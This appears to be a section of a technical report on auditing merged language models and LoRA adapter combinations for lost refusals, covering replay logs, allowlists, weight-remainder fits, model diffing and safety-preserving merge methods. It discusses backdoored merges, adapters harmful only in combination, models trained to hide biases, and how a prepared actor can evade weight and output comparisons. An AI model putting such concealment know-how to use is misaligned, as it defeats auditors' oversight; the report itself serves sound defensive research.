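Two users with the same adapters can end up with different models if the adapters arrive in different orders. Suppose a phone has two slots, and adapters A and B are similar to each other but not to C. If they arrive in the order A, C, B, the phone merges A with B and keeps C separate. If they arrive in the order A, B, C, then A and B take the two slots and C has to merge with one of them. There are about $3 \times 10^{31}$ ways to divide 40 adapters among eight slots, though the similarity rule would lead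 to only some of these.

### Auditing a model that exists for one answer

A service that has 100 adapters and uses up to three at a time can choose from 100 single adapters, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, or 166,750 combinations in all. Choosing 20 adapters from 260 gives about $4 \times 10^{29}$ sets, and the coefficients also vary with every prompt, so testers cannot work from a list of models. The model that answers a prompt may exist only for that answer, and nobody could have audited it beforehand.

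An auditor doesn't need to list the models, because the base model, adapters and router form a fixed system that handles a given prompt the same way each time. The auditor can send harmful requests to the whole service and let the router choose the adapters. This combined-model audit tests the mixture that a user would get for each request. An auditor who loads the adapters one at a time tests models that users may never encounter.

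The tests cover only the requests the auditor sends. The service might choose general-knowledge adapters for a direct question about making a weapon, but coding adapters with weaker refusals for the same question inside a programming task. Standard collections of harmful requests consist mostly of direct questions, so a service could pass them and still fail on harmful requests that resemble its ordinary traffic.

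### Refusals and misrouting

Neither *LoRA on the Go* nor *K-Merge* reports a refusal test. In *K-Merge*, Shenaj and colleagues acknowledge that merging adapters can weaken safeguards, and they advise testing for this before deployment. Their models were instruction-tuned, so they could easily have sent a few hundred harmful requests before and after merging. *LoRA on the Go* used pretrained models, which have barely learned to refuse, so the same test would reveal little.

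A useful experiment would be to add a safety adapter to a router's pool and record how often the router selects it for harmful requests. Refusals fell in the *LoRI* experiment even though every merge included the safety adapter, and a router could lower them further by leaving it out. The router's score measures how strongly an adapter reacts to the prompt, which may not match how much the prompt calls for a refusal.

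*LoRA on the Go* doesn't report how often the router picks the wrong adapter, but some of its results suggest that this is common. For two prompts that asked the model to describe a restaurant from a list of facts, the same five adapters scored highest. None of them was the adapter for the dataset the prompts came from, although the pool contained it. Using only the top-scoring adapter also gave worse results than using no adapter on translation, data-to-text and factual questions, even though the pool had adapters for most of the datasets in those categories.

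When the paper's adapters for mathematics, medicine and creative writing answered each other's test questions, only two of the six mismatches scored below the base model, both on school mathematics. The medical adapter scored 2.4% there and the writing adapter 1.4%, compared with 3.8% for the base model and 14.6% for the mathematics adapter. The base model's low scores probably reflect answers in the wrong format as well as wrong answers, since its 0.5% on a multiple-choice medical exam is far worse than guessing. These results don't show how a wrong adapter affects refusals.

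### Allowing only tested combinations

The most direct remedy is an allowlist that limits the service to combinations that have passed an audit. With one adapter per request at a fixed strength, this takes one audit per adapter plus one for the base model. If a request calls for anything else, the service can fall back on an approved adapter or the base model alone.

For a router, the operator would have to fix the coefficients and restrict which sets of adapters can be used. In *LoRA on the Go*, equal weights did 0.6 to 4.4 points worse than the router's weights, and using only a few adapters instead of 20 lost little, but the paper doesn't combine the two restrictions. A pool of 260 adapters still contains 2.9 million sets of three, so the operator would also need a smaller pool or would have to approve only the sets that appear often in the logs. The Alibaba image service shows that approving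 only common sets can work, since 68 pairs covered most of its requests that used several adapters.

An allowlist should identify each file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing the weights changes the hash, even if the adapter's name stays the same.

### Logs that can rebuild the model

When a service gives a dangerous answer, its operator needs to find out which model produced it. This requires a replay log, a record detailed enough to rebuild the exact combination of base model and adapters.

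| What to record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the base model | The same adapter on another version of the base is a different model |
| Hash of each adapter | An operator can replace the weights under an unchanged name |
| Coefficients after any rescaling | Programs treat the requested numbers differently |
| Merging method, settings and random seed | DARE drops different entries each time |
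| Router version and a hash of the whole pool | These explain why the router made its choice |
| Serving software, its settings and the chat template | These can change behavior without any change to the weights |
| Prompt, sampling settings and seed | These allow someone to repeat the answer itself |

Recording which adapters were used for each request takes little storage. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes and a coefficient takes 4, so a record of 20 adapters takes 720 bytes, and a million such records take 0.72 GB. Prompts are a bigger problem because they contain private information. An operator who keeps prompts only briefly can still use the adapter records to rebuild the model later, but can't recover the conversation.

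The replayed answer may also differ by a few words, since rounding can vary between machines and batches. This hardly matters for an audit, because auditors can send the rebuilt model many requests and measure its refusal rate.

*K-Merge* makes replay fairly easy, although it wasn't designed for this. The phone keeps a list of the adapters in each slot, and the running average weights them equally regardless of the order in which they were added. A manufacturer that still has the original files could therefore rebuild any slot from the list, apart from rounding differences, and test the combinations that exist on customers' phones without seeing their messages.

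### What 3,000 clean tests prove

An operator can also test a random sample of live requests. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a sample of 3,000 requests contains no failures, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is just under 0.1%. One failure raises the limit to about 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%. If the judge misses one failure in five, the limit for a sample with no detected failures is 0.125%. For a service with a million requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean a thousand failures a day.

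The limit applies only to that mix of requests and adapters. A sample of 3,000 requests has a 74% chance of missing a combination that always fails but appears in only one request in 10,000. Even if each request used a different combination, the sample would include only 1.8% of the 166,750 possible combinations. Random sampling is even less likely to find a secret trigger that ordinary users never type.

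Sampling ordinary traffic is nearly useless for testing refusals. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a service that answered every harmful request would have an overall failure rate of 0.1%, which is about the upper limit that 3,000 tests without a failure can establish. The auditor has to send harmful requests through the router, worded like the service's own traffic. If 3,000 of these produce no failures, the 0.1% limit applies to harmful requests of that kind. Few open models would pass that test, so the auditor would usually compare harmful response rates instead.

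Every change to the adapter pool weakens earlier test results, but a service that adds an adapter each day can reuse most of them with the scoring rule in *LoRA on the Go*. The coefficients depend only on the 20 adapters with the highest scores. If a new adapter doesn't reach the top 20 for a prompt, the model that answers that prompt stays the same. The operator can score the new adapter on the stored test prompts and repeat only the tests in which it enters the top 20.

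## Comparing a merged model with its audited parents

An operator can use a log to rebuild the exact model behind an answer, and a complete model card lists the parents of a public merge. If someone has already audited those parents, an auditor can compare the merge with them on weights, answers to the same requests, and internal states while processing those requests. Comparing weights takes the least compute because it doesn't require running the models.

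### The part of the weights that the parents don't explain

For a plain merge, an auditor who has the base model, the parents and the merged model can work the merging formula backwards. The auditor looks for the coefficients that bring the weighted sum as close as possible to the merge's actual change from the base, and then inspects the remainder:

$$R = \Delta W_{\text{merged}} - \sum_i \hat{c}_i\, \Delta W_i$$

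Here $\hat{c}_i$ are the fitted coefficients. Suppose a model has only three weights and the parents' task vectors are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). If the merged change is (1.5, 2, 0), both coefficients are 0.5 and the remainder is zero. If the merged change is (1.5, 2, 0.6), the coefficients stay the same but 0.6 remains in the third position, which is 23% of the whole change's length of 2.57. Neither parent changed the third weight. An undeclared parent, fine-tuning after the merge, or a deliberate edit could have changed it, and the parents' audits cover none of these.

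Fitting each tensor separately works better than fitting the whole model at once. R1T, for instance, copies its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. One pair of coefficients for the whole model would leave a large remainder, while separate fits should give each tensor a coefficient of 1 for the parent it came from and 0 for the other, leaving almost no remainder.

Fitting each matrix separately also makes small edits easier to see. Storing weights near 0.01 in bf16 causes a typical rounding error of about 0.000018 per weight. Together, these errors have a norm of about 1.5 over 7 billion such weights, but only 0.07 in one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. An edit with a norm of 1 is therefore easy to miss across the whole model but obvious if it is confined to one matrix. Small edits deserve attention because the number of edited weights did not predict the loss of refusals in Abliterlitics'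 *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a hobbyist's comparison of 12 altered versions of one Google model.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) turned this kind of fit into a public tool that reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-weight model instead of the full 15 GB. It samples the same positions in every model and requires the coefficients, including one for the base, to add up to one. This constraint makes the fit work on the task vectors, which usually point in very different directions. Otherwise the fit would work on the parents' complete weights, which are nearly identical (cosine similarities of 0.99 and above), and the coefficients would be mostly noise.

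The tool compares the remainder left by fitting a mixture of candidates with the one left by the best single candidate. The mixture removes nearly all of the single candidate's remainder for an exact merge, and about 40% for a merge that was then fine-tuned. But it also removes about 25% for an ordinary fine-tune of one candidate when the fit includes an irrelevant second model, so Bin Adil and Aamir call a model a merge only if the reduction exceeds 30%. The narrow gap between 25% and 40% matters because auditors would most want to catch merges that were then fine-tuned.

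The mixture removed 78% of the remainder on NeuralPipe-7B, a public SLERP merge whose maker had published the recipe. The recipe's coefficients varied by layer, and the fitted values for the attention matrices had a correlation of 0.999 with them.

The result depends on which candidate models the list includes. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and when the list included Monarch, the fit gave it a coefficient of 1.000. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the fit gave one of them a coefficient of 0.44, which is not a weight in any merge recipe. The only sign of a problem was that the fit reduced the remainder by a small amount.

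### Rebuilding TIES and DARE merges

TIES and DARE don't produce a weighted sum of whole task vectors, so fitting the merged change as a weighted sum of the parents' task vectors leaves a remainder even when nobody has added anything. Take parents with task vectors (3, 0, 1) and (0, 4, −2), and suppose TIES trims nothing. The parents disagree on the sign of the third weight, and TIES keeps the negative entry because it is larger in magnitude, so the merged change is (3, 4, −2). The closest weighted sum of the parents is about (2.76, 4.37, −1.27), which leaves a remainder of length 0.86, or 16% of the length of the merged change.

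DARE leaves a much larger remainder. If it drops a share $p$ of the entries, the remainder is about $\sqrt{p}$ times the length of the merged change, so dropping 40% leaves a remainder of 63%, and dropping 90% leaves 95%. An undeclared edit would be very hard to see in a remainder that large.

Monarch-7B is a DARE-TIES merge of three models with 60% of the entries kept. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered coefficients of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. But the mixture removed only 22% of the remainder, so by their own rule they could not certify Monarch-7B as a merge.

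For these methods the auditor should rebuild the merge instead. This requires the parents, the recipe, the version of the merging software and, for DARE, the random seed. If the rebuilt file has the same hash as the published one, that confirms the published model's origin. If it doesn't, the auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other to see where they differ, though a different software version can also cause small differences.

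Without the random seed, a plain DARE merge can still be checked, though less strictly. With two parents, each weight can differ from the base model by only one of four amounts, depending on whether DARE kept both parents' changes, only the first's, only the second's, or neither. If many weights in a matrix differ by some other amount, the matrix contains something besides the DARE merge of those parents. Rounding makes this check less reliable for the smallest changes.

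A remainder of zero shows where the weights came from, not how the model behaves. A plain stack of two adapters always leaves a remainder of zero, even for the pairs in *Colluding LoRA*, which are harmful only in combination. Other tests of origin have the same limitation. *AttnDiff* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on attention patterns that matched merged models to their source with a similarity of at least 0.998 under eight merging recipes. Because that similarity barely changes with the recipe, it can help trace a model's ancestry but can't detect lost refusals.

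### Answers that neither parent gave

The next comparison runs the merge on the requests from its parents' audits, with the same chat template, sampling settings and judge. In an invented example with 400 harmful requests, parent A answers 40 (10%), parent B answers 120 (30%) and the merge answers 80 (20%), exactly halfway between them. Comparing these overall rates isn't enough, because the merge could still be answering requests that both parents refused.

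| Parents' behavior | Requests | Merge answers | Merge refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 270 | 25 | 245 |
| Only A answers | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Only B answers | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Both answer | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The merged model answers 25 requests that both parents refused, which the overall rates don't show. It also refuses 10 requests that both parents answered, though that change is presumably welcome.

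Some of the 25 could be due to chance, because a model that samples its answers may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The auditor can measure this by running both parents again with a new random seed and counting how many of the 270 requests either of them now answers. If the count is 5, the merge has a problem, but if it is 20, the merge may be no less stable than its parents.

A paired count also shows whether the merge is less safe than parent A. The merge answers 55 requests that A refused and refuses 15 that A answered. If the two models were equally safe, these 70 disagreements would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a split of 55 to 15 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the merge had answered none of the 270 requests that both parents refused, its true rate of answering such requests could still be as high as 1.1%.

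When the parents' scores are far apart, a merged model can score between them and still perform badly. The plain Gemma merge's grading accuracy, for example, fell between its parents' scores but was too low to be useful. The auditor therefore also needs a minimum score for each behavior that matters, based on the parent that is supposed to supply that behavior.

### Choosing the requests

The comparison can start with the parents' audit sets, which should include harmless requests so that it detects excessive refusals. If whoever made the merge tuned its coefficients on some of these requests, the auditor needs new ones. Requests that combine the parents' fields, such as a dangerous chemistry question inside a programming task, are also worth adding, because an audit of a chemistry model or a coding model alone would probably not have included them. So are requests that a parent refuses in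 only six or seven of ten attempts, since a small shift in the weights could change how often the merged model refuses them.

An auditor can also use the models to find topics to investigate. At every position in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares these scores between a fine-tuned model and its base on ordinary web text. For each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, it takes the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts which tokens come up most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes, for example, may give "cake" a higher score in texts that have nothing to do with baking.

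Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 hidden biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, and then to conceal them. The top tokens, including "chocolate", pointed to at least a third of the biases. The researchers had the list of biases to match the tokens against, but an auditor without it would have to work out what to ask from a word like "chocolate".

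The findings depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual text revealed color words, which were part of a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor should therefore use text in the languages and subjects that the merged model's users will use.

For a merge, the most useful version would subtract the higher of the parents' scores instead of the base model's, leaving only the tokens that score higher under the merge than under either parent. Nobody seems to have tried this.

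### Inside the merged Qwen2.5 models

Testing a merged model's answers covers only the requests that someone tried, so it would help if the model's internal states could reveal a problem in advance. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, examined both answers and internal states in the same models. They used five methods to merge the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with the family's mathematics model and, separately, with its coding model.

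To measure behavior, they ran five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and sorted the subtasks by whether the merge did better than both parents, worse than both, or landed in between. Most results were in between. On hard mathematics problems the merges fell below both parents. SLERP did best, while TIES and DARE-TIES were often worse than both parents. (One caption in the paper describes all the merges as worse than their parents, which doesn't agree with the text.)

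To measure the models' internals, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on more than 160 tasks that involved reading grammatical properties of a text from the numbers in a model's last layer. Nearly every merge with the mathematics model beat both of its parents on word structure and sentence structure. The effect was weaker with the coding model.

The internal scores poorly predicted the benchmark scores. The strongest correlations, those for word and sentence structure, ranged from 0.14 to 0.33, and a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation. This may be partly because a probe shows that a classifier can find information in the model, not that the model uses it. Similarly, the Gemma merges still relied on many of the grading model's attention heads but could no longer grade.

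The study covers one model family, one layer and English grammar, and has no probe for harmful requests. The result is a reason not to treat good internals as evidence of good behavior, but it doesn't show whether a probe aimed at refusals would do better.

Researchers who design merging methods also compare the internal states of merged models and their parents, to repair performance. *SE-Merging* (2025) measures representation bias, the average distance between the final hidden states of the merged model and the relevant parent on the same inputs. *DARTS* (2026) measures the gap at each position in the text for merges of Llama-2-7B and trains a small correction for each task. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) finds that merging translation models suppresses language-specific features, mostly in the upper layers, and does more damage when the parents translate into different languages.

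An auditor could use the same distances to choose which requests to test. If the merged model's hidden state on a request is farther from both parents' hidden states than those are from each other, the merged model is processing the request in a way that neither parent's audit covered. The auditor would then have reason to test similar requests, though the weak correlations above suggest that many such cases would be false alarms.

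### Model diffing

Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, use the term "model diffing" for finding out what changed between two related models. They have mostly compared fine-tuned models with their base models.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examine the weight change in the matrices that write each layer's results and find the directions in which it has the largest effect. They then record how strongly the model's internal state points along these directions during normal use and flag any request that moves it outside the usual range, which they can do without knowing the trigger.

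They tested nine groups of models trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. The method flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered answers in eight groups and 67% in the ninth, and it wrongly flagged less than 1% of normal requests. They also ran BEAT, the detector that Chen and colleagues used on triggered merges, on five of the models. At a false alarm rate of 2%, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered requests, while their method caught at least 98.7%.

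The monitor works only when someone uses the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a million conversations through three public instruction-tuned models and had another model describe what activated each direction. This revealed real behaviors, such as Qwen's frequent use of emoji. They confirmed this on 50 suitable prompts, where Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers and the other two models in 26% and 6%. They point out that this kind of audit can't reveal a trigger that none of the conversations contains.

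Directions found in the parents don't carry over to the merge. In the 2×2 example from the start of the report, one adapter writes along the unit vector (0.45, 0.89) and the other along (1, 0). The strongest direction of their sum is about (0.96, 0.29), which matches neither, so an auditor would have to recompute the directions from the merge's own weight change.

Another approach trains a separate network, a crosscoder, to describe the internal states of two models with one shared dictionary of features. Each feature has a separate strength in each model, so a feature that is strong in only one of them marks a difference. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes because rare features hardly affect their training score. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves most of the dictionary for features that differ between the models. In ten test models with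 1 to 9 billion weights, this method found features linked to the fine-tuned behavior, which included false beliefs and broadly harmful conduct. Strengthening or weakening those features changed the behavior, so the link was causal.

The dictionary can cover more than two models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a score for each model's share of a feature. With a base, two parents and a merge, an evenly shared feature would score 0.25 in each. A feature with strengths of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.2 would score 0.75 in the merge, and an auditor would want to know what that feature does. However, training such a dictionary is a lot of work for one merge. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens for each comparison.

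*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes differences between internal states in words. For most of the models trained to keep a secret word, the description included the word, often without a specially designed prompt. The paper leaves audits of unknown changes to future work.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) is the most careful test of these methods and compares several of them on the same models. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five hidden behaviors, such as working whales into answers when a trigger appears. They trained one behavior in two ways, and for each of the six resulting models they made a variant trained to look normal without the trigger, giving 12 settings. Every method produced ranked lists of words. The best one, which translates the weight change into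 words, put a word for the hidden behavior in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

An auditor would do worse than Petrowitsch and colleagues, who knew which word to look for. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they were not detections. Someone who anticipates the test can hide a behavior from the weight comparison or from the comparisons of outputs and internal states, and no method Petrowitsch and colleagues tried resisted both kinds of evasion.

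An auditor who suspects one parent model can build the same merge with that parent's base model in its place and compare the two merges. Chen and colleagues' clean Llama merge was a control of this kind.

No published study appears to have used model diffing to audit a merged model against its parents. It is also unknown whether these methods would find a behavior that merging activates. In Chen and colleagues' altered models, the trigger does nothing before merging, so a diff of the parent alone may not reveal the behavior, even though the parent must already contain the weight change that later produces it.

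### Screening adapters by their weights

An adapter file already contains the difference from the base model, so no subtraction is necessary. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tests whether this difference alone is enough to identify a harmful adapter.

Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten came from ordinary training on good answers. Another 14 came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, with the preferences reversed, so that eight learned to prefer more harmful answers and six to prefer less helpful ones. Ten more came from writing a chosen direction into the adapter's matrices without training, and four were left over from a pilot study.

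A classifier then looked at three kinds of features in each adapter's weight change:

- its size, such as the norm
- its shape, meaning how evenly the change spreads over its directions
- its main directions, compared with those of the average ordinary adapter

The direction features mattered most, with coefficients about ten times those of the shape features and 30 times those of the size features. Size alone did not distinguish the two kinds of reversed training, but among the eight adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, it had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the harmful response rate.

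Across 24 adapters (10 ordinary and 14 trained with DPO), the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the harmful response rate on 330 HEx-PHI requests. That rate averaged 11.2% for the ordinary adapters, 26.6% for those trained toward harmful answers and 15.3% for those trained toward unhelpful ones.

This result is promising but weaker than it looks. All the ordinary adapters were trained with one method and all the altered ones in this comparison with another, DPO, so the classifier may partly be detecting the method. It gave nearly all the DPO adapters a score close to 1, including those that were barely more harmful than the ordinary ones. Harmless adapters trained with DPO would have shown whether the classifier was detecting harmfulness or the training method, but the experiment has none. Paul acknowledges that the correlation mostly reflects which of the two groups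 an adapter belongs to.

The classifier wrongly rated every adapter made without training as healthier than every DPO adapter. The adapters made without training also caused the model to produce gibberish, so it is unclear how a working adapter made that way would score. Still, a screen calibrated on one kind of adapter can give false reassurance about another, and a public library contains many kinds.

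Paul did not test stacks, or single adapters trained toward two goals at once. An auditor could compute the same features for a stack's summed weight change. At one second per pair, one machine could screen the 50 million pairs in a library of 10,000 adapters in about 19 months, compared with 95 years at one minute per audit. But there is no evidence yet that the screen would work on pairs, and the adapters in *Colluding LoRA* already fell in the gray area of another weight-based check.

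### Which audit work the comparison saves

Auditors can save the most work by storing the parents' answers. If each parent's audit kept its answers to the same 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests, comparing a merge with five parents takes 800 new answers, instead of the 4,800 needed if the parents are run again. A public record of answers would be much more useful for this than a single refusal rate on a model card, since a rate doesn't show which requests the merge answers differently.

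Comparing hashes and rebuilding merges also saves work. If the same merge appears under several names, one audit covers every copy that runs with the same template and serving software. If there is a large remainder between the published file and the rebuilt merge, the auditor learns within minutes that the parents' audits don't cover the file and can ask the uploader what else went into it.

The diffing method that translates weight changes into words needs a compute-heavy preparation step, but only once per base model. For a base like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has more than 160 merged derivatives, the preparation compute per derivative would be small.

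An auditor still needs the 800 answers from the merge itself, and a new set for each new coefficient, because behavior can switch abruptly between two similar mixtures. The comparison also can't detect harm that all the parents share. If every parent explains how to build a weapon, a merge that does so is within their range. Stored answers include triggered requests only if an earlier auditor already knew the trigger, so auditors have to search for triggers afresh on the merged model.

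## Merging methods designed to preserve safety

Comparing a merged model with its parents reveals lost refusals only after the merge exists. Several research groups have instead changed the merging step to preserve more refusals. Some of their methods repair a single fine-tuned model using an aligned model, meaning one that has had safety training, while others combine several models from different makers. Repair is easier because the developer usually still has the model from before the damage and can go back to it. Most published results concern repair.

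### Merging a fine-tuned model back into its original

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested a simple remedy, averaging the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the aligned model it started from. The merging coefficient $\lambda$ is the fine-tuned model's share of the average, so merging scales the weight changes from fine-tuning by $\lambda$. For a LoRA adapter, this is the same as loading the adapter with a coefficient of $\lambda$. The method needs no safety data or further training.

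They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on four harmless tasks: reasoning, medical conversations, programming and calling software tools. For each model they tried nine values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that did best on held-out examples of the task. They then sent the models the harmful requests in AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

The medical fine-tuning raised Llama's harmful response rate on HEx-PHI from 1.2% to 38.9%. Merging brought it down to 4.1% without lowering the medical score. Across all 12 pairs of model and task, merging lowered the HEx-PHI rate in ten and raised it slightly in two, both involving tool use. The task score rose in nine. But the four Llama merges still answered 2.4% to 6.4% of the harmful requests, two to five times the original model's rate, and some of HEx-PHI's 11 categories of harm did not improve.

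The procedure picks $\lambda$ by skill alone, so any gain in safety is a by-product. On the medical task, merging Llama with SLERP left a harmful response rate of 24.3%, compared with 4.1% for a plain average. As in the Gemma merges, the two methods do almost the same thing here, so the gap probably comes from the different values of $\lambda$ that the two searches picked. The SLERP merge had the better medical score (0.579 against 0.574), so it ranked higher within its group. The safety-aware tuning of Hammoud and colleagues avoids this problem by also scoring candidates on harmful questions.

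### Repairing only the layers that drifted

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeMERGE* that averaging the whole model reduces its skill unnecessarily. Their method tests each weight matrix in a LoRA fine-tune and changes only those that fail.

1. Subtract an unaligned version of the model, usually the pretrained one, from the aligned version. The difference $V$ in each matrix shows what alignment training changed there.
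2. Compute $C = VV^{\top}/\lVert V\rVert_F$. Multiplying the fine-tuning change $\Delta W_f$ by $C$ keeps roughly the part that lies in the directions alignment training used.
3. Compute the cosine similarity $\rho$ between $\Delta W_f$ and $C\,\Delta W_f$.
4. If $\rho$ is below a threshold $\tau$, replace the change with $\alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$. Otherwise leave it alone.

$\Delta W_s$ is the corresponding matrix in a separate safety adapter. The developer trains that adapter once per aligned model, on a few hundred or a few thousand harmful requests with safe answers, and can reuse it for every task.

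The example below shows one decision, using invented values and a threshold of 0.7. Each matrix is a column of two numbers, and alignment training changed each one by $V = (1, 0)$, so multiplying by $C$ keeps the first number and sets the second to zero.

| Matrix | Fine-tuning change | Part along $V$ | Similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.9, 0) | 0.95 | Leave alone |
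| 2 | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.4, 0) | 0.45 | Merge |
| 3 | (−0.9, 0.3) | (−0.9, 0) | 0.95 | Leave alone |

Suppose the safety adapter changes matrix 2 by (0.5, 0.1), and $\alpha$ is 0.8. The merged change is 0.8 × (0.4, 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.5, 0.1) = (0.42, 0.66). Its similarity is 0.54, which is still below the threshold, but the method doesn't test the matrix again.

Matrix 3 gets the same score as matrix 1, even though its change runs against alignment training. Reversing every sign in $\Delta W_f$ also reverses every sign in $C\,\Delta W_f$, so the cosine stays the same, and a fine-tune that exactly undid the alignment training would score as high as one that repeated it. Djuhera and colleagues describe the threshold as catching changes that are "orthogonal or opposed" to the safety direction, though the formula catches only the orthogonal ones. This weakness may matter little for the harmless fine-tuning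 they studied, but it could matter a great deal for a model whose maker set out to remove refusals.

They tested the method on two Llama and two Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each fine-tuned separately on school mathematics and on biomedical questions. The table averages their results over the eight fine-tuned models. DirectHarm is another public set of harmful requests.

| Model or method | Task accuracy, % | Harmful responses on DirectHarm, % |
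|---|---|---|
| Aligned original | 60.7 | 12.2 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 70.3 | 23.2 |
| Safety examples mixed into the fine-tuning data | 70.3 | 12.0 |
| Subtracting the task vector of a deliberately harmful model | 62.4 | 13.4 |
| Merging with the aligned original | 67.0 | 14.1 |
| SafeLoRA | 71.0 | 16.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 71.0 | 8.9 |

SafeMERGE kept all of the gain from fine-tuning and produced models that were safer on this test than the aligned originals, presumably because the safety adapter adds refusals that the originals lacked. It merged 28 or 29 of the 64 adapted matrices in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. The similarity test also improved the results. When the experimenters selected matrices by how far they had moved instead, Llama-3.1's mathematics score fell from 78.2% to 42.1%, and the merged model still answered 17.4% of DirectHarm prompts.

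The reported results somewhat overstate SafeMERGE's advantage. Djuhera and colleagues searched for the best threshold using scores on school mathematics and DirectHarm, which also appear in the results, and they picked the safety adapter with the lowest harmfulness score. Some of SafeMERGE's leads over other methods are also tiny. On HEx-PHI, the mathematics fine-tune of Llama-3.1 answered 6.3% of the requests after SafeMERGE and 7.2% with safety examples in the training data, a difference of three answers out of 330.

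The row for merging with the aligned original is meant to represent the method of Farn and colleagues, but task accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average in the rerun, while it mostly rose in their own experiments. The rerun's formula adds half of the aligned model's weights to the complete fine-tuned model. Taken literally, this would make every weight about 1.5 times as large and wreck the model, so the software probably did something else. In any case, the formula isn't the weighted average that Farn and colleagues proposed, so the row is weak evidence against their method.

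### Adding an alignment vector to an expert

Developers often build expert models by training a pretrained model on medical or financial text, so the expert may never have had safety training at all. No aligned original exists to return to, but an aligned sibling usually does. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduced MergeAlign, which adds both task vectors to the pretrained base at full strength:

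$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{expert}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

This is Task Arithmetic with coefficients of 1 and a particular choice of parents. It takes three or four minutes on one GPU. Unlike the merges by Hammoud and colleagues, it keeps both vectors at full size, so including the expert doesn't reduce the assistant's share.

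On Llama-3-8B, merging led two expert models to give safer answers with little loss in domain performance. The medical model gave safe answers to 67.8% of 3,021 BeaverTails prompts before merging and 99.7% after, while its average on five medical benchmarks fell from 61.4 to 61.3. The finance model went from 79.7% to 99.7% on the same prompts, while its finance average fell from 74.5 to 74.1.

Scores on individual finance tasks changed more than the averages did. The merged finance model scored 67.6 on questions about financial reports, down from 74.4. It lost 5.4 points on recognizing names in financial text and gained 8.8 on judging the sentiment of financial news. There was also little medical expertise to lose, since the aligned model scored 58.1 on the medical benchmarks without any medical training.

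MergeAlign did worse on other experts. With Qwen2.5 models, it made a coding expert safer with almost no loss of skill, but a mathematics expert lost both safety and mathematical skill. Ma, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with their Task Arithmetic baseline, which adds nearly the same sum with tuned coefficients. Their merge of Llama-3's assistant with a mathematics model was less safe than the assistant, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell to 54.6%, from about 80% for either parent. MergeAlign also depends on how safe the aligned model is. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave safe answers to 99.3% of the BeaverTails prompts, and the MergeAlign paper did not test a less safe aligned model in medicine or finance.

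### Keeping several models' changes apart

LED-Merging, by Ma, Liu and colleagues, is the only one of the four methods designed to combine two or three models with different specialties. LED stands for location, election and disjoint. They use the word "neurons", but the method works on individual weights.

- **Location:** For each parent, take a set of questions and answers from its field. Multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the answers. The weights with the largest products count as important. Do this for the parent and also for the base model.
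- **Election:** Keep only the weights that are important in both.
- **Disjoint:** Drop any weight that more than one parent has elected. Then add each parent's change at its remaining weights, and leave the base model's value everywhere else.

Suppose a model has five weights, and the method elects weights 1 and 2 for the assistant and weights 2 and 5 for the mathematics model. The merge takes the assistant's change at weight 1 and the mathematics model's change at weight 5. Weight 2 matters to both models, so the merge resets it to its value in the pretrained base. This avoids a collision but discards what both models learned there, which may help explain the loss of skill in the table.

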